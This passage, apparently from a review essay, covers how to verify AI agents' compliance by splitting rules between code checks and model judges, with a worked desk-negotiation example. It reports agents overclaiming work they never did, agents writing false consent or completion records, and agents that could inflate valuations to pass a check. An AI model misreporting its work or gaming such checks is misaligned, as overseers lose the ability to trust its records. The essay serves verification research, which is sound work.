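2. **Write the check.** A model lists the facts to read from the agent's record and writes a rule that combines them. For the deadline, the facts are two dates and the rule is that they are at most three business days apart. When the check runs, a model fills in the facts and code applies the rule.
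3. **Test the structure.** COVER rejects a check that only repeats one of its facts. A materiality check whose single fact is "the conflict is material" hands the whole question back to the model.
4. **Test the sources.** The facts must come from fields that the agent can't write.
5. **Test the sensitivity.** Changing some fact must change the verdict. If the disclosure goes out on Wednesday instead of Tuesday, the deadline check should fail it.
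6. **Test the invariance.** The verdict must stay the same when a program rewords the record without changing its meaning.

A criterion that fails any of these tests goes to a judge. Rhodes tried COVER on the credit agent's 73 rules, using 36 synthetic records. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Method | Criteria sent to code | Of these, really checkable | Share of all checkable criteria found |
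|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything to code | 73 | 49 (67.1%) | 100% |
| Unanimous vote of four models | 41 | 34 (82.9%) | 69% |
| COVER | 20 | 17 (85.0%) | 35% |

On the half of the data that Rhodes had not used to choose the settings, COVER was right about 9 of 10 criteria and the vote about 17 of 19. COVER beat the base rate of 67.1%, but its advantage over the vote is too small to mean much, since one more mistake would have put COVER at 80%. It also found only about half as many checkable criteria as the vote did.

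The gates rejected five of the vote's seven mistakes and let two through, so COVER's third mistake must have come from a criterion that the models had not agreed on. None of the gates tests whether the code covers the whole criterion. One of the agent's rules contained three obligations, but its check covered only one.

The study has other limits. The agent's rules come from a single deployment, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are now old, and a model assigned the reference labels for the regulatory text. Rhodes repeated part of the test on 53 FINRA rules that a person had sorted. Agreement was again low, with a kappa of 0.34 to 0.48, but this time every model tended to send too many rules to a judge.

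There is little evidence about newer models. Rhodes also tested one small reasoning model, which sent 92% of the judgment criteria in the agent's rules to code. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, let Claude Opus 5.5 assign any of 75 criteria for summaries, medical conversations and dialogue to one of four simple programs, such as a test for repeated phrases. It assigned none. Most of those criteria were loose, so this may have been correct, but the result doesn't show how a current frontier model would sort regulatory text.

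### Records that the agent can write

One of the credit agent's rules forbids it to set a field called "customer consent logged" to true unless the customer has explicitly consented. A program can easily read the field, but the agent fills it in, so if the agent records consent that the customer never gave, the program will find "true" and conclude that the agent followed the rule.

Agents' reports about their own work are often wrong. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended with a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) finds the same problem in a database field where agents record whether they have finished. A program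 can read this field without error and still count unfinished work as finished.

It therefore matters who wrote each record. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through a hypothetical case in which a firm's policy requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment. The agent keeps its own log, an authorisation server logs approvals, and the mail gateway logs deliveries.

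- For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in the chat window. The server's log is complete for that period and contains no approval, so the claim that every email met the policy is contradicted.
- For another, the server's log for that hour has been lost. The verdict on that email is undecidable, whatever the agent's log says.

Checking completeness also requires the gateway's log, because an agent's log can't show an email the agent never recorded. Even together, the three records can't show whether the person who approved an email understood it.

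*VeriCUA* (2026), a system for verifying agents that operate computers, separates "attested" evidence, such as the contents of a file, from "asserted" evidence, such as the agent's closing message. A checker can use asserted evidence to decide what to inspect further, but can't rely on it alone to conclude that the agent met a requirement.

### Drawing the line in advance

Designers can avoid much of this by sorting the criteria before the agent runs. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) recommend specifying which criteria code should check, such as data formats, and which a judge should check, such as subjective language. They propose this as future work and didn't test it. Their own tool relies on language model judges.

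They credit the idea to Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*. In that system, a model writes each constraint and tags it as a check in Python or in ordinary language. The tags show which constraints go to code, but a model still makes that choice. A wrong tag does less damage there than it would in COVER, because a judge later reviews the violations and may overrule them.

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) manually sorted 126 requirements for agents in customer service, cars and medical records, and found that code could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. Nearly all of these needed only simple checks, such as refusing to cancel a flight that has already departed. The other 33 concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense.

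That 74% does not predict results in other domains, because the researchers chose benchmarks with unusually exact rules and had language models write the medical ones. Of the 80 safety and security benchmarks they reviewed, 85% stated no requirement that anyone could verify.

Designers can also move a criterion from a judge to code by rewording it. One airline rule forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest replacing this with an exact rule that blocks compensation until the customer's reply matches the word "compensation". Code can enforce the new rule, but it would also block compensation for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

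A firm can't reword a regulation, but a person can sort its criteria by hand, and needs to sort each one only once because, by Rhodes's own account, whether a criterion is checkable depends on the criterion and not on the case. Rhodes nevertheless argues that a firm can't sort them by hand, because the decision comes up for every criterion on every action. At two minutes each, 5,000 criteria would take about 167 hours, or roughly four working weeks. That is tedious but feasible for a bank, although new rules will need sorting as they arrive and hard criteria will take longer.

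### Sorting the terms of a negotiated deal

For one criterion in a structured domain, a designer can ask these questions in order:

1. **Does it contain several conditions?** If so, split it and sort each part separately.
2. **Given all the facts, would a fixed procedure always settle it?** If not, send it to a judge, or ask whoever owns the rule to make it exact.
3. **Which records hold the facts, and can the agent write them?** If the agent is the only source, find another record or report that the criterion is undecidable.
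4. **Can a program do the computation for a case of this size?** If not, look for a witness or a short proof, and report the criterion as unsettled if neither turns up.
5. **Does the program give the right verdict just inside and just outside the line?** If not, repair it before using it.

None of these studies tested the whole sequence. To see how it works, suppose an office's agent buys 20 desks from a supplier's agent. The office requires that the deal cost at most \$12,000, that it be Pareto optimal for the two sides, and that both agents negotiate in good faith.

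Code should check the budget once someone has decided which costs count towards it. If the desks cost \$11,600 and delivery costs \$600, the deal is within the \$12,000 limit only if delivery doesn't count. The program should read the total from the supplier's signed order, because the office's agent could have left something out of its summary. Useful test cases are totals of \$12,000 and \$12,000.01.

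**The Pareto requirement** is also exact, but it needs facts that the conversation may not contain. Suppose the agents agreed on fast delivery and a one-year warranty, and the two sides value the options as follows:

| | Worth to the office | Cost to the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery in two weeks instead of six | \$500 | \$800 |
| A three-year warranty instead of one year | \$900 | \$300 |

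At the same price, slow delivery with the longer warranty would leave the office \$400 and the supplier \$500 better off. This alternative proves that the deal is not Pareto optimal. A program can check all four combinations here, but a deal with many more terms may need a solver.

In *Mind or Message?* (2026), pairs of agents reached agreement in 96.2% of 160 negotiations, but only 0.7% of the agreements were Pareto optimal. The transcripts read like competent bargaining, so a judge that reads only the conversation could easily miss that an agreement wasn't optimal.

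Before the negotiation, both sides should record their values where the agents can't change them. Otherwise the office's agent could claim afterwards that fast delivery was worth \$1,500 and the longer warranty only \$200. With those figures, the program would certify the original deal.

If the values are unavailable, the requirement can't be checked, and the report should include that fact. *Veritas* (2026) has a model write verifiers for agents' tasks and instructs it to skip any requirement it can't check from the evidence rather than invent a substitute. Skipping is better than guessing, but a buyer who sees only "passed" may assume the program checked the Pareto requirement too.

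**The good-faith clause** has to be split between code and a judge. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, shows how much code can check when agents bargain on a person's behalf. Programs check the log for several breaches, including accepting terms below the person's limit, acting without a required approval and revealing private information. Among 17 models, 48% of the agreements involved at least one breach, so reaching a deal is weak evidence of how the agent behaved. A language model judge checks only for false or unsupported claims to the other side, and Liu doesn't use its verdicts in the published results.

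Even the exact parts can cover less than the duty they stand for. Liu's program counts a limit as disclosed if the figure appears in a sentence with words about limits or authority. A hint that lets the other side work out the figure would therefore pass the check.

For the desks, code could check whether the supplier's agent handed over every document the office requested, and a judge would decide whether any statement was misleading. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) suggests a way to narrow the judge's task. Its judge receives a single claim and the source cited for it, while a program checks claims it can compare with a stored value. If the supplier's agent wrote that the desks were "suitable for heavy use", the judge would be given that sentence and the product's test report, not the whole negotiation.

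The separate verdicts must then be combined. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, uses a weighted average of the code's score and the judge's for some tasks. Averaging suits preferences, but with equal weights, a deal that breaks the budget and gets full marks from the judge would score the same as one that meets the budget and gets zero from the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) proposes a safer rule for hard limits, in which a rejection by code overrides a model's approval. Under that rule, the desk deal would be rejected for failing the Pareto requirement, despite the judge's approval of the good-faith clause.
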